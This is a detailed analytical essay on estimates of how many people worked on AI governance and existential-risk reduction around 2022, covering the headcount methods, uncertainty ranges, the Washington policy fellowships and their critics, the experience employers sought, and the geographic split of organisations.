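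Other mistakes stay within one row. An outdated page at AI Impacts has no bearing on how many people DeepMind employed. The realistic range is therefore wider than 70 to 128 and narrower than 41 to 203, and its width depends on how strongly the errors move together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in step. With the same correlation r between every pair of rows, the combined deviation is:

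√((1 − r) × sum of squared deviations + r × (sum of deviations)²)

The deviations add up to 45 on the low side and 117 on the high side, which gives these ranges:

| Correlation between rows | Range for the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70–128 |
| 0.3 | 58–159 |
| 0.5 | 52–174 |
| 1 | 41–203 |

Nobody has measured the correlation, and using a single value is a simplification, because the definition affects the count for CSET far more than the count for the Centre for the Governance of AI. A value of about 0.3 seems reasonable, since a few large rows in the table depend on the definition and many small ones hardly do. This gives a range of about 60 to 160. Even this modest correlation reverses much of the narrowing and makes Clarke's 60 plausible again.

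The ranges are also lopsided, which affects the central figure. The estimate for CSET is 10, with a range of 5 to 40. If the true number were equally likely to be above or below 10, and spread evenly on each side, its expected value would be about 16. Doing the same for every row raises the expected total from 86 to 104. Taken at face value, the ranges therefore give some reason to round up to 100, although part of the increase again comes from the doubtful upper bound of 40 for CSET.

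McAleese warned that he had probably left some organisations out of the table, and no version of this calculation accounts for them. The table has no row for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute or the Legal Priorities Project, both on Clarke's list, or for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Some of their staff may be among the ten in "Other". If none are, and each organisation had five people working on AI, the count would rise from 86 to 101.

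## 80,000 Hours' figures of 300 and 400 people

Hilton's first estimate was 300 people, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. It appeared in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours' article on AI risk, in August 2022, a month before McAleese published his count. Hilton put about a third of the 300 in strategy research, policy research and advocacy. On 19 December, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, he raised the total to 400.

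The first estimate took him three or four hours. He went through the organisations in AI Watch, Issa Rice's public database, and guessed what share of each one's listed employees worked directly on existential risk.

When a reader asked why the number was so low, Hilton compared it with the size of the effective altruism movement. He guessed that the movement had up to 10,000 engaged members, of whom one or two thousand focused on the long-term future or existential risk. He put the share working full time on AI risk at 10% and thought that was high. By his figures, 300 people would be 15% to 30% of the smaller group. The comparison is more useful for technical research than for governance, because Hilton assumed that nearly everyone he was counting belonged to the movement. As far as Muehlhauser knew, most of the people he had funded in AI governance did not share the movement's longtermist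 outlook.

### What AI Watch records

According to *Timeline of AI safety*, AI Watch began in late 2017. Its basic unit is a position, which links a person to an organisation and a job title, with start and end dates if known. Contributors enter positions by hand from archived team pages, LinkedIn, blog posts and Facebook.

AI Watch's instructions for contributors include searches for common mistakes. One search finds people at the same organisation who share a surname, because "Alex Ray" and "Alexander Ray" may be the same person. Others find duplicate job entries and people who seem to hold two current jobs at one organisation, often because an end date is missing.

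Missing end dates are a serious problem for a headcount. When Rice last updated the site, on 21 May 2023, it listed 7,982 positions, and 5,819 of them (73%) had no end date. Some of those people still held the job, and others had left without anyone recording it. The site was also falling behind in recording new jobs. Recorded job starts fell from 801 in 2021 to 397 in 2022, although McAleese listed six technical safety organisations founded in 2022.

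The database was little help in separating governance from technical work, so Hilton had to do this himself, organisation by organisation. Rice warned in *AI Watch* that most positions had no category yet. Contributors had recorded a subject for only 141 positions, including 50 in technical research, one in policy and one in strategy.

Hilton also had to discard many of the names on AI Watch. It lists 58 people under the Future of Life Institute, including the actors Morgan Freeman and Alan Alda, and 25 under the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, including Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018. It lists 160 under CSET, about three times the 53 full-time staff CSET reported after its first three years. AI Watch also shares its data with Org Watch, a companion site about organisations outside AI safety, and lists 4,245 people, including Hilton, with no organisation.

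The total from lists like these depends heavily on the share of names the estimator counts. Counting one in 16 of the CSET names gives 10 people, which was McAleese's figure, while counting one in four gives 40.

### The missing organisations

A reader called jskatt made the opposite complaint, that AI Watch left out people who clearly belonged. In a comment under McAleese's post on 18 November 2022, jskatt wrote that the database had "seemed very bad" when they checked it a few weeks earlier. They could not find the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alignment Research Center, Conjecture, Apart Research or several well-known independent researchers. They thought it strange that some of the most widely read introductions to AI safety relied on it.

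One of those introductions, an overview of effective altruism by 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, also gave the figure 300, but for technical researchers alone. It cited AI Watch among other sources, and Todd thought the number was more likely too high than too low. Someone who saw "300" in both places could easily have thought the two sources agreed, but Hilton's figure for technical researchers was only 200.

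By May 2023, AI Watch listed 21 people at Conjecture but still had no entry for the Centre for the Governance of AI or Rethink Priorities. McAleese had counted ten people at the centre and eight at Rethink Priorities, together about a fifth of his total of 86. AI Watch listed Allan Dafoe, the centre's founder, under four other employers. Its entry for Open Philanthropy had only four names, all technical researchers. Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking, was listed under a former employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

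These gaps should make an estimate from AI Watch too low, especially for governance, but old job records and honorary advisers raise it. When Hilton used the database again in December, he got the highest of his three governance estimates, so the overcounting may well have been the larger error, unless McAleese missed many people.

### The December revision

Hilton raised the figure on 80,000 Hours' website from 300 to 400 in December 2022 and explained his method on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 January 2023. He wrote that the new figure was meant as a better estimate and did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers. The increase is therefore not evidence that the field grew by a third in four months or that ChatGPT had an early effect.

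He counted full-time equivalents, including researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety, strategy or governance. He left out engineers who built AI systems that safety researchers might use, and people whose work on current harms might also reduce existential risk. He also excluded work on neighbouring problems, such as improving how institutions make decisions and preventing war between great powers. This last exclusion affects governance more than technical research. An analyst who studied how to keep the United States and China from fighting would not count, even though such a war is one of the dangers that people in AI governance worry about.

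Under these rules he made three estimates, each with a 90% interval. One used AI Watch again. Another adapted a model by Gavin Leech, a doctoral student who had tried to measure how much academics contribute to AI safety. The last used McAleese's table with small changes to its categories. The governance shares and the bottom row of this table are calculated from Hilton's numbers:

| Basis of estimate | Governance | Technical | Governance share |
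|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 151 (51–359) | 196 (76–536) | 44% |
| Leech's model | 100 (48–268) | 580 (125–1,848) | 15% |
| McAleese's table | 81 (36–193) | 267 (110–552) | 23% |
| Geometric mean | 107 | 312 | 26% |

The three estimates of how many people work on governance are fairly close, with the highest less than twice the lowest. The estimates for technical research differ much more, and the governance share ranges from about one in seven to more than two in five. 80,000 Hours summarised the result as "three quarters technical", which is an average of these widely differing estimates.

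### Leech's argument about academics

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Leech argued that the usual headcounts missed a great deal of relevant work. They covered people at organisations connected to effective altruism and left out academics who studied similar problems for other reasons. For example, many computer scientists try to make AI systems robust, so that unexpected inputs don't cause them to fail. Their aim is to make the systems more useful, but some of what they learn might also help to control a much more powerful system.

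Leech started with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000, and then estimated what fraction of their work was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make present-day systems safer. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with present-day safety, and SL is the share of present-day safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech then discounted the result by 80%, so five academics in adjacent fields counted as much as one person working explicitly on the control of advanced AI.

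Suppose, for illustration, that C is 70%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.0035 + 0.002, or 0.55%. In a field of 90,000 academics, that comes to 495 people, or 99 after the discount. SL appears in both terms, so doubling it to 20% doubles the answer, and setting it to zero removes the academic contribution. The result therefore depends directly on how relevant the safety of current systems is to the safety of far more advanced ones, which people disagreed about.

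Leech meant the model as a lower limit. He left out industry, the best-known academic safety centres and everyone outside technical AI, and he thought 80% was a harsh discount. He concluded that academics contributed at least as much as the groups people usually counted, to within an order of magnitude.

Several readers thought the discount was too small. The technical safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He thought the core problems needed focused attention and that people trying to do something else would rarely solve them. He guessed that the explicit safety groups produced about 70% of the value. He also pointed out that Leech had found nine notable academic contributions over two decades, and had then named two from the explicit groups in a single year that seemed more significant. Another reader thought that working without existential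 risk in mind might reduce useful output by anywhere from 10% to 98%.

Todd accepted the central point but noted that most problems get some accidental help from neighbouring fields. Leech's argument therefore lowers the priority of AI safety only if AI safety gets more of that help than other causes do. Leech later wrote of his post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

### What Hilton took from Leech

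Leech had set out to measure indirect work, which Hilton's definition excluded, so Hilton adjusted the share of academic computer science that counted as relevant. He also added an estimate for relevant academics outside computer science, whom Leech had left out. This group includes political scientists and lawyers, so it is the part of the model that matters most for governance.

He also split Leech's list of organisations into technical and governance groups. The list was two years old by then, and had been criticised in mid-2022 in the comments on tlevin's *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022). Leech had listed 34 people at the Future of Humanity Institute, where tlevin counted an AI safety group of four. The counts differed partly because Leech had included strategy and policy staff. But Leech agreed that his numbers were out of date, and explained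 that he had counted the institute's research scholars because he expected their programme to grow, which it didn't.

A few of the governance entries look better. Leech listed 5.8 people at CSET, which is closer to the four or five that McAleese's critic seemed to have in mind than to McAleese's ten. But he listed seven at AI Impacts, and a research intern there thought it had never employed more than about four.

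The figure of 100 from Leech's model is weaker than it looks beside the other two, because it combines a dated headcount with Hilton's judgement about academics, and the original model barely covers governance.

### How three estimates became 400

Hilton combined the three estimates with a geometric mean. To average three numbers this way, one multiplies them together and takes the cube root:

governance = ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

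technical = ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

The sum is 419, which rounds to the published 400, and technical research makes up 74% of it, or about three quarters.

A geometric mean gives less weight to an unusually high number than an ordinary average does, which suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two or three. The choice hardly matters for governance, where an ordinary average gives 111. Leech's 580 raises the ordinary average for technical research to 348, and using ordinary averages for both would have given a total of 458.

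The estimate for governance stayed at about 100 people while the total rose from 300 to 400, so the whole increase was in technical research.

However, the governance figure stayed stable partly by luck. Hilton's August estimate relied on AI Watch alone and gave about 100 people. When he went through the same database more carefully in December, he counted 151, and the average came back down only because the figures from Leech and McAleese were lower. For technical research, his AI Watch count was almost the same as before, at 196, and the other two sources raised the average.

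The governance estimate falls to 90 without AI Watch, and is 111 without Leech and 123 without McAleese, so it stays near 100 whichever source is left out. The total is more sensitive to the choice of sources, because leaving Leech out of both calculations lowers it from 419 to about 340, not far above the original 300.

### The range for governance alone

Hilton published a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 for the total but no combined interval for governance. The calculations here are not his, but they use his assumption that the estimates are approximately lognormal. Under that assumption, the true figure is about as likely to be half the estimate as double it.

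If the three governance estimates err together, all of them too low or all too high, averaging does nothing to reduce the uncertainty. The combined interval then runs from the geometric mean of the low ends to the geometric mean of the high ends:

low end = ∛(51 × 48 × 36) ≈ 45

high end = ∛(359 × 268 × 193) ≈ 265

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, each interval extends a certain distance either side of its midpoint. The distances are 0.98 for AI Watch, 0.86 for Leech and 0.84 for McAleese, and for the average of the three the distance is:

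√(0.98² + 0.86² + 0.84²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.52

Converted back from logarithms, that is a factor of about 1.68 in each direction. The midpoints of the three intervals average 109, slightly above the 107 from Hilton's means. Applying the factor to 109 gives an interval of about 65 to 180.

The errors are probably not independent. Hilton applied one definition to all three sources and made the judgements himself, so if he was too strict about what counted as direct work, he was probably too strict for all three. The sources also cover many of the same organisations. But each source has its own faults too. AI Watch has outdated job records, Leech's list was old, and McAleese allowed for few people outside the organisations he knew. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors gives an interval of about 50 to 225, which seems a fair reading of the evidence. Clarke's 60 is inside that interval but just outside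 the one for independent errors.

Hilton's published interval of 200 to 1,000 suggests that he allowed for some shared error too. Repeating the calculation for technical research and adding the lower and upper bounds to those for governance gives a total of about 220 to 715 with independent errors, and about 145 to 1,080 with errors that move together. Hilton's interval is wider than the first range and narrower than the second.

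Combining the sources also hides a difference in coverage. Hilton wanted to include advocates, but McAleese's table left out most of them, and Hilton described only minor changes to its categories. The McAleese estimate is therefore probably too low for the group Hilton had in mind. One commenter on the August article was trying to get US guidance for AI companies to recommend isolating and testing any system that could improve itself. That is direct work under Hilton's rules, but McAleese's method could easily have missed it.

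### Support staff

Hilton made a separate estimate of 770 full-time equivalents in complementary roles, which 80,000 Hours rounded to 800. He calculated the ratio between researchers and staff in 2022 at each organisation for which AI Watch had enough data, then used the average ratio to estimate the support staff for the whole field.

The 90% interval runs from 2 to 2,357. The low end is absurd for a field of 400 people, since a single mid-sized think tank employs more than two support workers. It is probably that low because Hilton assumed that the ratio followed a normal distribution. If ratios differ greatly between organisations, a normal curve wide enough to fit them extends to zero and below.

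Including all of an AI company's staff in the average ratio would also exaggerate how many people support safety work, because many who aren't researchers sell products or manage customers. OpenAI has the longest list in AI Watch, with 326 names. The estimate also leaves out some jobs that 80,000 Hours' August article called complementary, such as journalism and earning money to donate, which don't appear in staff lists.

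Hilton did not divide the 770 support staff between governance and technical work. Dividing them in proportion to the people doing direct work would put about 200 in governance, but there is little reason to think that a policy think tank and a machine-learning laboratory need the same amount of support.

### Why Hilton stopped after two days

The revision took Hilton about two days, and he thought more work would not improve the estimate enough to change anyone's decision. The increase from 300 to 400 was large in percentage terms, but the problem is very neglected either way. The scoring table in 80,000 Hours' framework supports his view, since a problem with 300 people working on it scores about 7.0 for neglectedness and one with 400 scores about 6.8. Even the scores for the ends of his interval, 200 and 1,000 people, differ by only 1.4 points.

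He also doubted that more time would fix the poor data or settle what counted as direct work. He expected his errors about individual organisations to roughly cancel out.

This reasoning is sound for his purpose of helping readers choose between global problems, but it is less convincing for other uses. A funder deciding whether to train more AI governance researchers would plan differently for a field of 65 people than for one of 180. Spending two more days asking a dozen organisations for staff numbers might have narrowed that range considerably.

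A reader called Sanjay asked how many people *should* be working on the problem, because the article did not make clear whether 80,000 Hours wanted 500 or 500,000. McAleese answered in October 2025 that a few thousand full-time equivalents seemed like a minimum, judging by the resources that similar past problems had required.

### David Krueger's objection

The most fundamental criticism came from David Krueger, an academic whose research group is listed in McAleese's technical table. He questioned the value of publishing such a number at all. 80,000 Hours' estimate also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and he commented there that stressing neglectedness and "direct" work could be counterproductive.

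More AI researchers were independently becoming concerned about powerful AI, and part of his worry was that a count that left them out might make them feel they didn't belong. He thought it could encourage an attitude of "us" against "them".

He also questioned whether anyone could separate direct from indirect work. Researchers trying to reduce existential risk did not know which approaches worked best, and he suspected that what agreement they had came partly from talking mostly to each other. Other researchers did technically indistinguishable work but were not counted. He wanted the field to develop clearer ideas about which work specifically reduces existential risk, and to seek agreement on them well beyond its own community.

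Nobody replied to him under the post. Hilton had partly anticipated the point in August, when he wrote that people outside his count did a lot of relevant work. He also had a reason to exclude them, since 80,000 Hours' framework already accounts for accidental help under solvability, and including them would have counted that help twice.

That answers the arithmetical part of the objection, but it doesn't settle who counts as working directly on the risk. This problem is at least as serious in governance as in technical research. If export controls on chips turn out to matter more for catastrophic risk than any paper on AI treaties, Hilton's 100 leaves out some of the people who did the most. The choice of whom to count also greatly affects later figures. 80,000 Hours now estimates that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from advanced AI, a broader description than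 the one Hilton used for his 400.

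## Seniority and prior government experience

None of the 2022 headcounts recorded how senior people were or whether they had worked in government. McAleese's notes on the Leverhulme Centre come closest, because they separate senior research fellows from research fellows, but his table doesn't show which of them he counted.

The remaining evidence is indirect. One class of policy fellows from 2022 had biographies detailed enough to tally their experience. The rest, mostly press reporting and employers' accounts of the staff they wanted, dates from after ChatGPT's release. Seniority and government experience also need to be measured separately, because an engineer with 15 years in industry may have no experience with government, and a 25-year-old may have spent three years on a senator's staff.

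### Fifteen fellows in Washington

In 2021 Open Philanthropy advertised fellowships that would place people who knew about AI or biotechnology in policy jobs in Washington, at federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks. It told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that it wanted to enlarge the community of people working on areas of US policy relevant to its longtermist grantmaking.

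Open Philanthropy's entry requirements for fellows favoured expertise over political experience. It asked applicants for placements in agencies and Congress to have several years of professional experience. Think-tank fellows needed several years of research and writing experience, and preferably a PhD, though recent graduates could apply as junior fellows. Applicants did not need a policy background, and Open Philanthropy expected most fellows to have none. They needed permission to work in the United States, and posts that required a security clearance could exclude non-citizens.

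Fellows heading for agencies and think tanks trained for eight weeks, about seven hours a week, and then had two months to find a host. Those heading for Congress trained full time in Washington for three weeks. The fellowship covered the cost, so hosts gained full-time staff without using their own salary budgets. Similar programmes had more offers than fellows. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. This is decent evidence that offices lacked technical staff, though it doesn't show how many they would have hired with their own money.

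Open Philanthropy put $2,869,940 into the 2022 class. With 15 fellows, that comes to about $191,000 each, including training and grants to some of the hosts. Open Philanthropy also published a short biography of every fellow, which makes a small tally possible:

| | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 5 |
| Placed at a think tank | 7 | 3 |
| Placed in a federal agency | 1 | 2 |
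| Placed in Congress | 2 | 0 |
| Junior fellows | 3 | 1 |
| Had held an earlier post in a federal agency | 3 | 1 |

The three AI fellows with earlier federal posts had not been senior officials. One had been a paralegal at the Federal Trade Commission, one had held a science fellowship at the National Science Foundation, and one had worked as a fellow on a Census Bureau project about bias in AI. A fourth had taught physics in Guinea for the Peace Corps, which a generous definition would count as a federal post. None of the ten fellows listed an earlier job in Congress.

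Several were nevertheless well into their careers. One had been a senior director at the American Psychological Association, handling its relations with federal agencies, and another had been a senior solutions architect at the chip company NVIDIA. Three of the ten had PhDs and two more were finishing theirs.

Ten people are too few to support strong conclusions about a whole field. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 11% to 60%, and this sample wasn't random. The fellowship sought out newcomers to policy, so it probably had fewer former officials than the established think tanks did. But people who apply for a year in Washington are more interested in government than the average researcher in Oxford, and some of them will have worked in it before.

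It is also unclear how many of the ten belong in a count of people governing catastrophic risks. One went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on equity in civic technology, work that McAleese's definition would exclude. If all ten belonged, they would be about a tenth of a field of 100.

### Horizon and its critics

Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, ran the first class and then co-founded the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service to continue the programme. By then, Open Philanthropy had invited applications for a second class. Applications were due in September 2022 and placements began in 2023, so these fellows applied before ChatGPT's release and started after it.

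Horizon paid most fellows $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000, as Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023). It set these salaries with government pay in mind because he didn't want to attract people who would leave once they saw an ordinary public salary. The fellows and their hosts chose what to work on, including technology infrastructure in Africa and auditing AI tools for equity.

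Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

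Critics objected to Open Philanthropy's influence and to its funding of congressional fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on distant dangers would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and that licensing would protect the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had given one of those companies, OpenAI, $30 million in 2017, and Muehlhauser sat on the board of another, Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

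Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon operated independently of Open Philanthropy and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, said that the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot's team worked for it as consultants. He also denied that money motivated its funders or grantees, and argued that licensing would burden the richest AI companies most.

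The placements are not in dispute. A few days later, Fortune (2023) went further and described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That seems too strong, since Open Philanthropy had published the first fellows' names, their hosts and the size of the grant on its website. Skaggs had a better point, because someone dealing with a Senate office could easily meet a "Horizon fellow" without learning who paid the fellow's salary.

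Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings suggest the share was very large. Granted AI, a grants database, lists about $12 million to Horizon from four foundations. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that in 2023. Another supporter that Horizon named publicly, the Maurice Amado Foundation, gave $10,000. The filings cover only foundations, so gifts from individuals could lower the share somewhat.

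The evidence is mixed on whether the fellowship screened candidates for concern about catastrophic risk. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Both statements could fit a programme that hoped to attract people worried about catastrophe but also admitted others. Anyone counting only the people motivated by catastrophic risk would therefore have to ask each fellow.

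The fellows in important offices were junior and mid-career staff with unusually good access, and that access explains the criticism better than their rank does. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said that its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy and was concentrating on a biotechnology commission. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on matters related to the CHIPS and Science Act and then got a permanent job there. At least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum with the heads of the big technology companies in September 2023.

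The fellowship had no route for senior people in those years. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a call for the 2025 class, still offered only entry-level and mid-career roles. By July 2026 the fellowship had a senior tier that paid at least $190,000, compared with $130,000 for ordinary fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

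The programme also gave its fellows the government experience they had lacked. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an undated assessment for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service, though the evaluators thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. More than 80 fellows had started placements by early 2026, and another 35 were due to start that year, according to the Horizon Institute's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. A count of government experience made in 2026 would therefore be a poor guide to how much the field had in 2022.

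### What employers wanted in 2023

In semi-structured interviews in June 2023, a small number of people who were hiring in AI governance at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies described the staff they wanted. Two more people discussed technical work that would help governance.

All the organisations wanted people who could develop policy. Demand had risen because there were more chances to get policies adopted. Few people could do the work, partly because it requires two skills that rarely go together. Someone designing a licensing scheme for AI companies, for example, has to judge whether licences would reduce the risk and know which agency could issue them and under what law.

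Interviewees said that experience in or near the relevant institution was very helpful for developing policy, but not strictly necessary. It taught people how decisions were really made, which often differed from the official procedure. This knowledge doesn't transfer well between countries. One reader of the findings pointed out that a person well qualified to develop policy in Britain might be badly underqualified to do it in the United States or China.

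Research organisations had a related problem with supervision. The Centre for the Governance of AI particularly wanted researchers who could run a project with little oversight. Rethink Priorities had recently hired a research manager, after the lack of one had held back its growth. This suggests that both had more promising junior staff than they could supervise.

The interviewees also described where junior researchers tended to fall short. Many were more comfortable with abstractions and knew too few concrete facts, such as what powers an agency has, how a government had regulated cybersecurity, or what competition law allows. Some spent too much effort learning which organisation was working on what, though this is easy to pick up later and many employers gave it little weight. Weak writing held some people back, and others struggled to break a large question into useful parts. For jobs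 inside companies or political institutions, it also helped to come across as mature and professional.

These were anecdotes about some junior researchers, and nobody asked the employers how many juniors they had. An organisation's interest in a type of candidate also didn't necessarily mean it was about to advertise a job.

A survey later in 2023 gives a similar picture, with some numbers. Justen, Base and Li of the Centre for Effective Altruism conducted it for the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run effective altruism organisations. They sent questions to 54 AI safety experts at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and 19 (35%) replied. Eleven of them worked on governance, eight exclusively and three alongside technical work.

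The experts said which groups they would like to see more outreach to. Those working on governance ranked them as follows:

1. information security experts
2. current policymakers
3. promising doctoral students in machine learning, tied with graduate students in policy

Respondents overall asked for more seniority and for expertise that outsiders would recognise, and some suggested outreach programmes for experienced professionals. But the governance group also ranked students third, which suggests it wanted beginners as well as experienced people.

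The ranking is also a poor guide to which groups the field lacked. Respondents were asked about the value of additional outreach and told to allow for how hard each group was to reach, so a group could rank low because the field already had plenty of its members or because they were hard to reach.

Justen and colleagues warned readers not to treat the answers as representative. They described them as the views of experts "who are well-known to experienced CEA [Centre for Effective Altruism] employees". Respondents had filled in the survey quickly, and splitting the 19 replies into governance and technical groups left so few in each that the differences might mean little. One respondent changing their mind could plausibly have altered the order.

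### Was the field mostly junior?

Employers' desire for more experienced people is weak evidence that the field consisted mostly of junior people, though it may have. A shortage of experienced people is the gap between the number employers want and the number they can get, so it can exist whatever the current mix of staff. For example, a field with 60 experienced people that needs 80 has the same shortage as a field with 20 that needs 40.

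Vacancies make the problem worse, because hard jobs to fill stay open longer. Suppose a field hires ten junior and ten senior people a year, and that a junior post takes one month to fill and a senior post takes ten. The average number of posts open at any moment is:

junior = 10 × 1/12 ≈ 0.8

senior = 10 × 10/12 ≈ 8.3

Ten of every eleven open posts would be senior, even though half of the people hired were junior. So employers asked about their hiring problems would talk almost entirely about senior staff.

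Employers in many mature professions also complain about a lack of experienced candidates, so the complaint is only weak evidence that a field is mostly junior. To illustrate with invented figures, if employers had a 95% chance of complaining in a mostly junior field and a 75% chance in any other, and both kinds of field were equally likely beforehand, hearing the complaint would raise the probability that the field is mostly junior from 50% to only about 56% (0.95 ÷ 1.70).

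Rethink Priorities' trouble with supervision is better evidence, because it concerns the balance of staff an organisation already had. The field's youth supports the same conclusion, since few people in 2022 could have had 15 years' experience of governing catastrophic AI risks, though others could have been senior in another field.

However, CSET was one of the largest employers in McAleese's table, and its staff probably included a good number of people who knew Washington. While recruiting for CSET in 2019, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that hiring technical people with no policy experience was risky, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. A few people connected with the field were very senior. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, went on to oversee technology and national security policy in the Biden White House and then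 to run the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation. Jeff Alstott also worked in the White House before going to RAND.

The share of people with government experience also depends on how the field is defined. McAleese left out government officials, who are the most certain to have such experience. If 20 of 90 researchers and advocates had once worked in government, the share would be 22%, and adding ten serving officials would raise it to 30%. Clarke's guess of 60 allowed for civil servants, so the share could differ between the two estimates even if Clarke and McAleese agreed about every researcher.

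Most people at the research organisations were probably early in their careers, alongside a small group of experienced people who were in high demand. Washington think tanks such as CSET probably had a different mix. Neither judgement is precise enough to give a percentage.

The evidence had hardly improved by April 2026. Experienced political operators and people with both technical and policy knowledge still seemed scarce, but most of the data behind that impression was unpublished. The June 2023 interviews were still about the fullest public account of what governance employers were looking for. By 2026, some 15 to 20 fellowships were preparing people for governance and policy work, and at a rough guess several hundred people a year were finishing them. At least a few of these programmes left places unfilled, perhaps because too few applicants met their standards.

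More training does not quickly produce experienced staff, partly because employers often had to choose between a young person who shared their concern about catastrophic risk and an experienced outsider who might not. One person working in AI governance grantmaking thought the young person was usually the better hire, because people gain experience with time but may not gain motivation. That person also doubted that a background in advocacy was worth as much as people assumed, since even advocates rarely find out which of their efforts worked. This person had entered grantmaking early in their own career, and others in the field worried that its funders had too little direct experience of advocacy.

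## Where the people worked

Most of the people in the 2022 counts worked for organisations based in Britain or the United States, with roughly equal numbers in each. It is hard to say more precisely where they lived, because several employers let staff work from anywhere, and McAleese's table omits government officials and lists no employer based in continental Europe or China.

### Clarke's five hubs

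In January 2022, Clarke named five hubs for longtermist AI governance work: the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China. Clarke gave no headcount for any of them and noted that some organisations didn't belong to a hub.

The Bay Area had Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit through which AI companies and other groups try to agree on good practice) and several technical safety organisations. People there worried more than average about misalignment, the danger that an AI system will pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Clarke thought they were culturally close to Silicon Valley and to the rationalists, an online community that is devoted to clear thinking and took up AI risk early. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a LessWrong discussion from mid-2023, one participant complained that nobody could become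 an expert on existential risk from AI without living in Berkeley. Another thought this was overstated but partly true.

For Washington, Clarke listed the US government and CSET. People there developed, promoted and implemented American policies, and had more in common with the rest of the city's policy world than with Silicon Valley.

The British list was the longest and included the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), DeepMind, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the government. People in Britain tended to worry about a wider range of dangers. Even the best-known British institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, had few people to spare. A participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled that around 2019 it had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation but got about a fifth of one junior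 person's time.

For the European Union, Clarke named the European Commission's draft AI Act but no employers. Clarke dated the draft to 2020, but the Commission published it in April 2021. The Act mattered beyond Europe because of the "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide since a separate European version of a product would cost more. For China, Clarke gave only the country's name.

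### A split by headquarters

McAleese's count from September 2022 can supply some of the missing numbers. He didn't break it down by country. The split below, which is not his, assigns everyone at an organisation to the city where it had its main office in 2022.

| Headquarters | Organisations and McAleese's estimates | People |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | GovAI (Oxford, 10), DeepMind (London, 10), Center on Long-Term Risk (London, 5), Leverhulme Centre (Cambridge, 4), Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (Cambridge, 3) | 32 |
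| United States | CSET (Washington, 10), OpenAI (San Francisco, 10), Open Philanthropy (San Francisco, 5), AI Impacts (Berkeley, 3) | 28 |
| Spread across countries | Rethink Priorities (8), Epoch AI (4), Future of Life Institute (4) | 16 |
| Unknown | Other | 10 |
| Total | | 86 |

On these figures, the Bay Area had 18 people, London 15, and Oxford and Washington 10 each. The British row includes the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *Trustees' report* (2022) gives a London address.

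Britain's lead of four people means little. If CSET had four or five people working on existential risk, as McAleese's critic seemed to think, the American total falls to 22 or 23. If the three dispersed organisations count as American, the United States leads by 44 to 32. There is a case for counting them that way, because Rethink Priorities is an American corporation and the Future of Life Institute has its main address in the United States. Rethink Priorities was also Epoch AI's fiscal sponsor in 2022, which means it provided the project's legal and administrative home.

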